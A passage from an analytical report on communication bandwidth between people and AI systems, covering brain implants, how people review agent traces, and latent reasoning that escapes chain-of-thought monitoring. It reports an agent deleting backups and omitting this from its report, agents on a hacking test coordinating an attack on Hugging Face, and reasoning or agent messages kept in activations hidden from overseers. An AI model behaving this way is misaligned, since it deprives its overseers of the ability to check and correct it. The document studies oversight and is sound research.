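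Harrell moved a cursor by imagining movements of his right hand. A second decoder turned the signals into a speed and direction, and a third registered a click when he tried to squeeze his hand. With the latest cursor decoder, he could start each day after less than a minute of calibration on average.

### Speeds and errors

The table converts speeds into bits as for a skilled typist, assuming five letters a word and 1 bit a letter, so 12 words a minute equal 1 bit per second. The handwriting result comes from the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, the peer-reviewed typing result from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), and the 78-words-a-minute result from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.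 The other peer-reviewed figures come from Harrell.

| What the person attempts | Words a minute | Errors | Bits per second | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 18 | 6% of letters, under 1% after autocorrection | 1.5 | Peer-reviewed |
| Typing with ten fingers | 22 | 1.6% of words | 1.8 | Peer-reviewed |
| Speaking aloud | 30.6 | Under 1% of words | 2.6 | Peer-reviewed |
| Speaking silently | 49.7 | 3.5% of words | 4.1 | Peer-reviewed |
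| Speaking, with a 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | About 25% of words | 6.5 | Peer-reviewed |
| Typing with ten fingers (Neuralink) | 40 | Not given | 3.3 | Company claim |
| Speaking (Neuralink) | 75 | 5.8% of words | 6.3 | Company claim |

These bit rates are not adjusted for errors. If the wrong words are as hard to guess as the others, an error rate of 3.5 percent removes up to 0.4 of the 5 bits in each word, and a rate of 25 percent removes up to 2 bits. Errors could therefore reduce both Harrell's silent speech and the 78-word-a-minute system to about 3.8 bits per second. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, or 13 bits per second, which is faster than any implant in the table.

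Harrell still communicated much faster with the implant than before it, averaging 56 words a minute in daily use, compared with 6.8 through expert interpreters. Using the implant, he kept a full-time job and produced nearly two million words. He rated 53 percent of his sentences as entirely correct and 26 percent as mostly correct, and corrected another 13 percent himself.

At 56 words a minute, two million words take about 580 hours, so Harrell was speaking for roughly 15 percent of the time the system was on. Averaged over all 3,800 hours, he conveyed about 0.7 bits per second. The rest of the time, he was doing things like listening, reading and using the cursor, or the system was idle. A decoder twice as fast would have saved him up to 290 hours, but would not by itself have given him more to say.

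Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of squares, one of which lights up as the target. A correct selection from N squares counts as log₂(N − 1) bits, and a wrong selection cancels a correct one. On a grid of 196 small squares, Harrell reached 2.90 bits per second with the implant, or one correct selection every 2.6 seconds, and 0.80 bits per second with an eye tracker. With 36 larger squares, Harrell reached 1.67 bits per second with the implant and 2.59 with the eye tracker. The eye tracker, which needs no surgery, would therefore have suited Harrell better for pressing a large "Stop" button.

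Neuralink (2024) reports a higher cursor rate of 8.0 bits per second for its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, and CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports a company record of 11.32. Both figures come from the company, and CHIP.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and formulas. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company puts an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. If the figures hold up, the best implant user has slightly outperformed a typical mouse user, and the record has risen by about 40 percent in two and a half years. Musk's figure of one megabit per second is still about 88,000 times higher than the record.

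Cursor rates also can't be compared directly with the rates in the table, because they are calculated as if every target were equally likely. BrainGate, a research consortium, lists a 2017 result both as 39 correct characters a minute and as 3.7 bits per second. At 1 bit per letter, 39 characters a minute is only 0.65 bits per second.

### Claims without published data

Neuralink began its speech trial, called VOICE, in October 2025. As of May 2026, FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* listed October 2028 as the completion date and showed no results. In a demonstration in March 2026, a participant with ALS spoke through the implant without moving his lips. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* reported that the system needed a few seconds to produce the words and still made mistakes. A post on X on 28 October gave a speed of 75 words a minute. According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), a Russian news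 report, this was one participant's speed in the first week of use.

Two days later Musk posted that output "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that the prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification. The prototype is less than half as fast as conversation.

The same article describes a new function that lets a user start an agent based on Musk's AI model Grok and give it a task through the implant. This connects a brain directly to an AI agent, but the user still sends ordinary sentences. At 75 words a minute, the owner of the accounting firm would need 8 seconds to send the ten-word request about the backup. Typing it took 12 seconds, and saying it at 160 words a minute would take about 4.

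Merge Labs has published even less. Swetlitz, Rai and Tong reported for Bloomberg in May 2026 that it had raised $252 million to build a device that stays outside the brain. The company is one of several working with ultrasound and has considered genetically altering brain cells so that a device can detect and change their activity more easily. It is not yet clear what kind of device it will build, and there are no results to convert into bits per second.

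Other methods can already read some language from outside the skull. Meta trained a decoder on about 22,000 sentences that nine volunteers typed while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. Each volunteer spent ten hours in the scanner. Because they were typing, the experiment can't show that reading the brain is faster than using one's hands.

### What more electrodes can improve

Paradromics' *Think Fast*, a company preprint, reports over 200 bits per second in sheep, the highest rate for any of these devices. Researchers played tones to a sheep, used an implant in the hearing area of its brain to decode which tones it had heard, and calculated the mutual information between the tones played and the tones decoded. This is a fair way to measure a device, but the researchers chose the tones, so the result doesn't show how fast a sheep or a person could choose what to say. A person's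 attempts to speak may also be harder to decode than a clear sound.

If the result carries over to people, the device would no longer be the main limit on how fast they can communicate. Jiang objects to the merger argument on the grounds that the limit would then be the person, who still has to decide what to do or say next. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the brain states a decoder can recognise in them, and the messages the person confirms. Adding electrodes directly increases the signals recorded and usually helps the decoder recognise brain states, but it speeds up confirmed messages only until their rate depends on how fast the person makes choices. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, especially for people who have lost the use of their muscles, and much smaller gains later.

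Jiang also argues from evolution that a stream of intentions far faster than behaviour would need a kind of timing that brains never evolved. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies, perhaps because the brain has to stay in step with muscles whose speed has hardly changed. The argument is suggestive, but the frequency of a rhythm doesn't determine how much information each cycle carries, and Jiang reports no new experiments.

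The trials provide some support for both sides. Harrell's speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute when he stopped trying to produce sound, so physical effort had been slowing him down. One participant in the typing study improved from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 with practice, using the same decoder design, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. An implant user can evidently become faster without more electrodes. But these gains bring paralysed people closer to the speed of healthy ones, while the merger argument depends on implants far exceeding that speed. No published result is close to showing this.

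### Signals the person did not choose to send

A possible reply, based on Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's point about unconscious movement, is that if the brain handles far more information than people deliberately express, an implant might use some of it. Jiang accepts that better implants could detect what a person is attending to, which movement they are preparing and whether something has registered as an error.

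Suppose the owner watches an agent's commands appear on a screen, and an implant detects an error response when `-delete` comes up. The agent could pause before the owner had time to press a button. If half the commands were acceptable and the signal were right four times in five, it would carry 0.28 bits per command with no extra effort from the owner. An answer to a permission prompt can carry 0.19 bits at current approval rates. These numbers are invented. The signal would also appear only if the owner understood what the command did.

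Such signals are less suitable for giving instructions. Jiang points out that a word can become active in the brain as one of several candidates, and that people prepare movements and then cancel them. If an agent responds to a reaction the owner didn't mean to send, pausing usually does little harm, but deleting files could do a lot. The owner would therefore have to confirm the decoded message before the agent acted on it, which again takes a deliberate choice.

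### Thinking in words

The merger argument also treats language as only a way to send finished thoughts, when people often work out what they want while putting it into words. The owner may have only a vague wish for more disk space. Writing "delete the oldest backups" makes the owner consider which backups those are, and may bring the retention rule to mind. Musk has repeatedly predicted "conceptual telepathy", an exchange of thoughts without words, according to *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026). An implant that transmitted the vague wish would save the owner the time it takes to write the sentence, but the owner would also skip the thinking involved in writing it.

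Other people and language models already know what words mean, but a pattern of activity in one person's brain has no agreed meaning, so researchers have to train a decoder before they can use it. The fastest communication implants all rely on language. They decode brain activity into letters or speech sounds and use the predictability of English to correct mistakes.

People don't think only in words, and an implant might one day transmit a shape or route that someone pictures, as a drawing does now. Implants would then usefully supplement language for some tasks, as pointing does. But that is no reason to expect people to communicate rules, reasons and exceptions better without words.

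### Writing into the brain

Keeping up with an AI system would also mean taking in its output. So far, devices that put information into the nervous system have mainly replaced or imitated a sense. Cochlear implants have stimulated the auditory nerve since the 1960s. The start-up Science has developed a chip called PRIMA that sits at the back of the eye. Glasses film the scene and send it to the chip as infrared light, which the chip converts into electrical stimulation. Swetlitz and colleagues report that people with vision loss can use it to make out shapes in black and white and to read, whereas earlier technology produced only flashes of light. PRIMA was still awaiting approval for commercial use in May 2026.

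Some devices stimulate the brain. Jiang cites an experiment in which electrodes gave a person artificial touch sensations from a robotic arm, and this improved the person's control of the arm. Neuralink is working on a vision implant called Blindsight.

These devices work because the senses have an orderly layout. Neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in the scene, so a chip that stimulates a patch of cells makes the user see a spot of light in roughly the right place. The user's brain still has to interpret the spots. A PRIMA user who reads "The backup is complete" sees letters and has to understand the sentence as any other reader would.

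Nobody knows which pattern of stimulation would transmit the concept directly, so that a person understood "retention rule" for the first time. Understanding it involves knowing about laws, dates and client records, and connecting them to what this firm does. People learn these things through different experiences, so a pattern copied from one brain would probably not mean the same thing in another.

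Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes, and copying it into someone else would not create the same fit. Stimulation might speed up learning by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge could be written in directly.

More input capacity would help little for someone with healthy eyes, because the optic nerve already carries millions of bits per second, while reading takes in only about 20 bits per second. A device that put conclusions directly into the brain would make oversight harder. When an agent reports in writing that a backup is complete, the owner can decide whether to believe it. If the agent could write that belief into the owner's brain, the owner might have no reason to check.

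## Reading what an agent has done

An owner who can doubt a written report still needs time to check it. The agent's trace usually contains the information needed, but it can be very long. Suppose the backup agent ran 300 commands, each with about 100 words of reasoning and output. The trace would be about 30,000 words long and take just over two hours to read at 238 words a minute. That is half as long as the job took, and more than five times as long as an owner who supervises ten agents has for each one per day.

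Large groups of agents produce far more to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, or 146 eight-hour days.

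Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message and no time left for the roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents. They gave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", which used about $400,000 of computing credits.

### Review when output doubles

Software companies face a milder form of this problem. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, and a colleague normally reads each one before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then it labelled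 about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI, and the additional ones tended to be larger.

Each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review.

Yet developers didn't have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes afterwards. Automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people no longer caught, or human comments may rarely have prevented such failures. The figures don't measure whether anyone still understood the code as well as before, and reviewing code is one way colleagues learn what it does. The backup job would have counted as a success in the same statistics until someone asked for the old records. The figures also come from a single company with unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may see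 smaller changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent even in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

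### Twelve questions

A reader with limited time has to know what to look for, and the twelve challenges that Bansal and colleagues describe can serve as a checklist. Most of their examples are hypothetical, but the first one in the table describes a real event.

| Direction | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to user | What can the agent do? | ChatGPT plots made-up data because its code tool has no internet access, although it can browse the web by other means |
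| Agent to user | What is it about to do? | An agent that frees up server space deletes project documents the user meant to review first |
| Agent to user | What is it doing now? | A shopping agent finds that the cheapest store won't ship until next month |
| Agent to user | Did it cause side effects? | An agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal |
| Agent to user | Did it achieve the goal? | A 100-page literature survey may contain invented references |
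| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? | An agent plans a business trip as a holiday, with a resort far from the meeting |
| User to agent | Which preferences should it respect? | An agent puts personal data in a shared document despite an instruction not to |
| User to agent | What should it do differently next time? | After feedback, an agent handles unusual names correctly but stops sorting the orders by date |
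| Both | How can the user verify its behaviour? | A bug fix is so convoluted that it takes a long time to review |
| Both | How can it behave consistently? | The same request yields a chart of downloaded data one day and of data from the model's memory the next |
| Both | How much detail is right? | A user misses one harmful change to a scheduled post among dozens of routine notices |
| Both | Which past interactions matter? | A research assistant has to pick out the relevant discussions from years of work with a scholar |

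The backup report showed that the agent had achieved the goal but left out the side effect, a deletion. A list of all 300 commands would have included the deletion, but the owner would have had the same problem as the user with dozens of notices.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents should describe surprising steps more fully than expected ones, which makes sense because an expected step carries little information. But the agent has to guess what the owner expects. An agent that doesn't know about the seven-year rule may treat deleting old backups as routine.

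### What people miss

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well people find errors in an agent's work. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Its display lists the agent's plan, actions and interim summaries next to a series of screenshots. In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at the same time. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

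| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Most of the errors were small. In the one failed pizza order, which also included side dishes, the log listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained two. The participant believed the log. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

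Many participants focused on the final answer, or opened the trace only if something looked odd. This catches implausible results, but nothing in the backup report looked odd.

Some participants also changed their standards. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. An automatic check against the original request would have marked this as a failure, so the user has to make part of the judgement.

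### Three shorter displays

The trace was tedious to read, so the team designed three summaries of it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a short written explanation of the answer, with its claims linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge finished answers.

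| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's approach was sensible. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page.

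But people also struggled without the sequence of steps. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They wanted an overview they could scan quickly, with details they could open for any part. They also asked to see what the agent had looked for but not found, and which other options it could have chosen.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built such a display. It put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace, and clicking on one highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

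| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. A perfect verdict would have carried one bit of information, since half of the answers were wrong. The actual verdicts carried about 0.19 bits each with the old display and 0.35 with the new one, and each took almost four minutes.

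With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant. Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Still, the study found no evidence that a better layout helped people find more errors.

The ticks may have made people more confident. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. A checklist for the backup job would have had a tick beside "backup runs successfully", and could have helped only if the list of assumptions had included "the firm no longer needs backups older than two years".

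### How oversight affects the overseer

These participants worked for an hour at most and knew they were being tested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who oversee agents for long periods gradually lose the abilities they need for it. The argument builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and follows events less closely, but still has to step in when something unusual happens.

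People who oversee agents save effort by relying on signs of quality. Experienced developers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, so people have little reason to drop them.

Training could make the problem worse, even if nobody intends it. If developers reward a model for work that users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model will tend to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries make users even less likely to read closely, so the next round of approvals reinforces them.

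The evidence for the whole chain is incomplete. Much of the evidence that people lose skill comes from other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the paper describes the training loop as potential. People refuse less often as a session of approval prompts goes on, which fits the argument, but that decline happens over hours and the argument concerns years. The loss would also depend on the kind of knowledge. The accountant never knew how to repair a backup job, so could not lose that skill. The accountant would have needed knowledge of the firm's records to object to the deletion, and that knowledge could fade if an agent handled the records every day.

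One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that an agent acts, while a search engine returns results for the user to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better displays will solve the problem. The reply is that a display still requires attention, and overseers run out of it. Even fresh readers missed almost half of the errors with the new Magentic-UI display, which supports this reply.

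The proposed remedies therefore include changes to how overseers work as well as to the interface. Overseers could regularly do a task without AI, take turns, and record their own view before they see the agent's. Suppose the owner had written down "tonight's backup works, and we still have all the old ones" before opening the report. The owner might then have noticed that nothing in the report matched the second half of that sentence, and asked about it. The paper also recommends comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs, and watching whether the summaries become smoother as overseers tire. These measures take time, and early evidence suggests that people like systems less when the design makes them think harder.

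### Interfaces made for one task

An agent can also write a small application for the user to explore. Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, propose this as an alternative to chat. In a chat, the agent has to turn tables and maps into sentences, and the user has to work out what to ask next and type it. The application can show the tables and maps directly and offer likely next steps as buttons, so the user only has to recognise the right one. A price filter, for instance, shows the user that price matters and lets them set a limit.

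In one example, a user with a provisional driving licence and a dog wants to rent a car in Sydney and return it in Melbourne. The agent reads the rental companies' policies and builds a page with suitable offers and an estimated total cost. When the user clicks on a suggestion to compare surcharges for new drivers, the agent adds a table of fees that still takes the user's budget into account. In a chat, these results would scroll out of view.

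The backup agent could have produced a page with a chart of disk usage and a table of deleted files, sorted by year. The owner might have seen "2021" and "2022" in the table and remembered the retention rule, and could have clicked on a year to see the commands that deleted its files.

Xie and Xie demonstrate their system with three worked scenarios and leave user studies for later. They cite an earlier experiment in which generated controls took less mental effort and time than text alone, but could work less well when they offered too few options.

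They also describe cases where a generated page does harm. In one, a user writes that something is wrong with their approach to work but can't say what. The agent responds with a productivity dashboard full of scores and methods to choose from. This imposes the agent's idea of the problem when the user needed room to form their own.

The same thing could happen to someone checking an agent's work. A page for the backup job might show the job's status, its running time and the free disk space, all in green. If it had no table of deleted files, the owner couldn't get to the deletion by clicking. Xie and Xie keep a text box on every page for questions the agent didn't foresee, but the owner still has to think of the question.

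### Speed of a dashboard

Loosmore claims that a well-designed dashboard conveys "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than an equivalent prose summary, but gives no measurement. The eye can take in far more information per second than reading supplies, but this doesn't show that the agent's owner learns faster from a dashboard.

Suppose the owner wants to know when disk usage dropped. The answer is one of 240 minutes, so it again carries 7.9 bits in any format. The times in the table are assumptions, apart from the reading speed in the second row.

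| What the owner looks at | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 240 readings, at one second each | 240 s | 0.03 |
| The sentence "Disk usage fell sharply at 2:10" | 1.5 s | 5 |
| A chart | 0.5 s | 16 |

The chart is 480 times as fast as the list but only three times as fast as the sentence. Loosmore's claim therefore holds for a chart compared with raw data but not, in this example, for a chart compared with a good summary. The chart also lets the owner spot a drop that nobody has pointed out, whereas someone has to know that the drop matters before writing the sentence.

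Finding the drop is only part of the work, because the owner still has to work out what it means. If that takes a minute, and the display makes the search k times as fast, the whole check speeds up by a factor of:

(t_search + t_understand) / (t_search / k + t_understand)

If searching takes 240 seconds and understanding takes 60, making the search 480 times as fast (k = 480) speeds up the whole task by a factor of 300 / 60.5, or about 5. Even an instant search could not raise the factor above 5, because understanding would still take 60 seconds. In the Magentic-UI study, people who caught an error were about 1.2 times as fast with the new display. The display was mostly text and screenshots, so the study didn't test charts directly, but the speedup was far short of orders of magnitude.

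Loosmore proposes a fairer test, in which the same people would do similar tasks with a faster way to give instructions, such as speech, and with a dashboard in place of prose reports. Researchers would time the planning, the interruptions and the review. Loosmore expects the dashboard to save the most time in review. The test should also count missed errors, because a display can shorten a review by making people feel sure too soon.

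### Who decides what to leave out

The choice of what to plot determines which kinds of damage the owner can see. The disk usage chart would reveal the deletion only because deleting files frees up space. If the agent had overwritten the 2021 accounts with a file of the same size, the line would have stayed flat.

Writing a summary involves the same kind of decision. If a report mentions ten of the agent's 300 commands, its writer has picked one of about 10¹⁸ possible selections, which takes about 60 bits to specify. The owner can check each of the ten against the trace, but an omission leaves nothing to look up. A report that mentions no deletions looks the same whether the agent deleted nothing or its deletions were left out. One participant in the last Magentic-UI study could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search had been complete.

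When the agent writes the report, the owner relies on its honesty and its judgment of what matters. If a second AI model wrote the report instead, the owner would rely on that model. Many programmers already rely on AI this way when they review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. A reviewer can check an AI's explanation against the change itself. Using AI to rank changes is riskier, because the reviewer may never open the ones ranked lowest.

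Random sampling doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, and it can show that an agent is often careless, but it rarely catches a single serious mistake. An owner who reads ten random commands out of 300 has a 3 percent chance of seeing the one that deleted the backups. If 30 of the commands were harmful, the owner would have about a two in three chance of seeing at least one.

A simple program could instead list every deleted file, whether or not the agent thought it was important. The owner would still depend on the programmer's definition of a deletion, which might not include overwriting. But the definition is short and fixed, so someone can check it once and rely on it for every job. The owner could also ask the agent to "list everything you deleted, with its date" in every report. This gives the owner some control over what the report leaves out, but only for kinds of damage the owner anticipated.

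## What written text leaves out of a model's internal state

A list of deleted files shows what an agent did, but not what its model considered beforehand, such as moving the archives to another disk instead of deleting them. If the model wrote about that option in its chain of thought, the owner can find it in the trace. If it considered the option without writing it down, that reasoning existed only in the activations, the lists of numbers that represent the model's internal state.

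### 16.6 bits per token

The best-known estimate of how much text leaves out comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, one token carries at most:

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

That is about the size of a single number in an activation, if the computer stores each number in 16 bits. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the total is:

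4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

This is nearly 4,000 times as much as the token can carry. *AI 2027* gives a more cautious ratio of "over 1,000 times".

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that the loss happens in two stages, first when the model reduces the activation to probabilities and then when the software picks one token. Suppose the backup agent's model gave "delete" a probability of 55 percent and "move" 40 percent. The trace would show only "delete", and the owner would not see how close the agent came to keeping the files.

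Both totals are upper limits. A five-letter English word carries only about 5 bits, so a typical token carries less than a third of its 16.6 bits. Correcting only the text figure raises the ratio of activation bits to token bits to about 13,000. But the activation also carries less usable information than the 65,536 bits needed to store it, because many of its 4,096 numbers vary together and small changes in them often make no difference to what the model writes.

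In another sense, the text leaves out nothing. A standard language model computes its activations from the text so far by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the model and the complete text can run it again and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The activations give that person no additional information. But the owner has only the text and can't do billions of multiplications in their head, so they know almost nothing about the activations. They are missing the results of a computation, much as someone who reads a shell command is missing its effects.

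### The route through attention

Information also gets from one step to the next inside a model by a route other than text. Through a mechanism called attention, the model can look up activations from earlier tokens while it works on the current one. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, therefore goes too far when it claims that everything except the chosen token is "deleted" as far as the next step is concerned, and that stored activations don't change this. The post is right that storing activations only saves the model from computing them again, but the model reads them whether they are stored or recomputed.

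*AI 2027* describes the restriction more accurately. Information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through a token. Suppose a 60-layer model works out at layer 50, while processing one token, that the disk is full. At the next token, only layers 51 to 60 can use that result. If the next piece of reasoning needs all 60 layers, the model has to write "the disk is full" and process those words from the first layer.

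The 16.6-bit limit therefore applies mainly to long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. It doesn't limit how much the model retains from what it has read. An agent that has read a 30,000-word log can use activations from every part of it, even if it has written only one sentence.

### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning removes the restriction by letting the model pass activations from step to step in place of tokens. An early example is Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe how such models work:

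1. The model reads the question as usual, up to a marker that opens the reasoning.
2. It takes the activation from its last layer and feeds it back in at the first layer, where the next token would normally go. It repeats this several times.
3. After a marker that closes the reasoning, it writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compare how much information the two kinds of reasoning could pass on. Let R be everything in a full solution that matters for the task, C the written reasoning and x the question. If C has N tokens from a vocabulary of V, then:

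I(R;C|x) ≤ H(C|x) ≤ N log₂ V

For latent reasoning L with T steps, each made of g activations of d numbers, the limit is:

I(R;L|x) ≤ T × g × d × B

Suppose a solution has ten steps. Written reasoning at 20 tokens a step uses 200 tokens, which carry at most 16.6 bits each, or about 3,300 bits in total. Latent reasoning with one activation of 4,096 numbers per step uses 40,960 numbers. If each number reliably carries B bits, the total is up to 40,960 × B bits, or about 655,000 bits when B is 16. Latent reasoning has the higher maximum unless B falls below about 0.08.

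A model with more capacity doesn't necessarily use it. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It did no better with latent steps than with no reasoning at all. The training signal mainly reached the first latent step, and the later ones improved little. Training worked better when the model learned from written solutions whose steps were replaced with activations one at a time, as Hao and colleagues had done with Coconut.

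Ferreira and colleagues tested two newer methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, on a model with about a billion parameters. Both methods train the model to learn from a version of itself that writes out its reasoning.

| Reasoning before the answer | Correct, school maths | Correct, common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Latent (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |
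| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |

In maths, latent steps gave most of the benefit of written steps but never outperformed them, even though the written steps were only short equations. On the common-sense questions, no kind of reasoning helped. Ferreira and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies (Cui and colleagues; Dilgren and Wiegreffe) in which removing the latent steps didn't reduce question-answering accuracy. The latent channel is thousands of times wider than text, but it has so far carried less useful information, at least in these small models.

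Chen and colleagues report that accuracy rises with the amount of written reasoning a decoder can recover from the latent steps. This suggests that the steps are useful when they hold roughly what a written solution would. The measurement can't show whether they also hold something words could not express, because it covers only what the decoder recovers as text.

Large models may do better, but they are expensive to train this way. A model learning from finished text can be trained to predict every token at the same time, because all the earlier tokens are already available. It has to compute latent steps one after another. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had put latent reasoning into its best models, and guessed that this cost was the reason. They expected the benefits to outweigh the cost by April 2027. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque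 serial depth* lists other proposed designs whose steps no longer consist of ordinary words, including "full-bandwidth transformers" and blends of several tokens.

The Alignment Forum post suggests instead that a model write several tokens at each step of its reasoning. Four English tokens per step would raise the ceiling from 16.6 to about 66 bits, and people could still read everything. But they would have four times as much to read, and the post acknowledges that it doesn't solve the problem of producing several good tokens at once.

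### Agents that exchange activations

The same reasoning applies to messages between agents. Suppose one agent has read the 30,000-word trace of the backup job and hands the work to a second agent. A 250-word summary leaves out nearly everything the first agent noticed. If the first agent sent its activations, the second could look up whatever it needed, including details that seemed unimportant at the time. At one token per word, the activations from one layer would take about 250 megabytes, which a network link can carry in seconds. *AI 2027* imagines agents that keep their long-term memory as lists of numbers and share some of it with all the other agents at their company.

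Sending activations instead of text helps less than the difference in size suggests. If both agents run the same model, the second can recreate the activations by reading the trace, so sending them saves computing time but adds no information. If the agents run different models, someone has to train a translator first, as with signals from a brain.

People would lose the most if agents exchanged activations instead of text. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could at least read any message one agent had sent another, but they would have had to decode even a single message if it had consisted of activations.

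### What a model can put into words

So far, this section has treated an activation as one block of 65,536 bits. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied which parts of an activation a model can report, mainly using the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated how a small change in an activation h affects the activation at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

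J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is a table of numbers that converts a middle layer's activations into the terms of the last layer. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list of words. The averaging picks out words the model could produce in many situations, not only those it is about to produce in this one.

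One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared on the list in the middle layers. When the team swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unwritten middle step produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The pattern was therefore part of the reasoning, not just a by-product of it.

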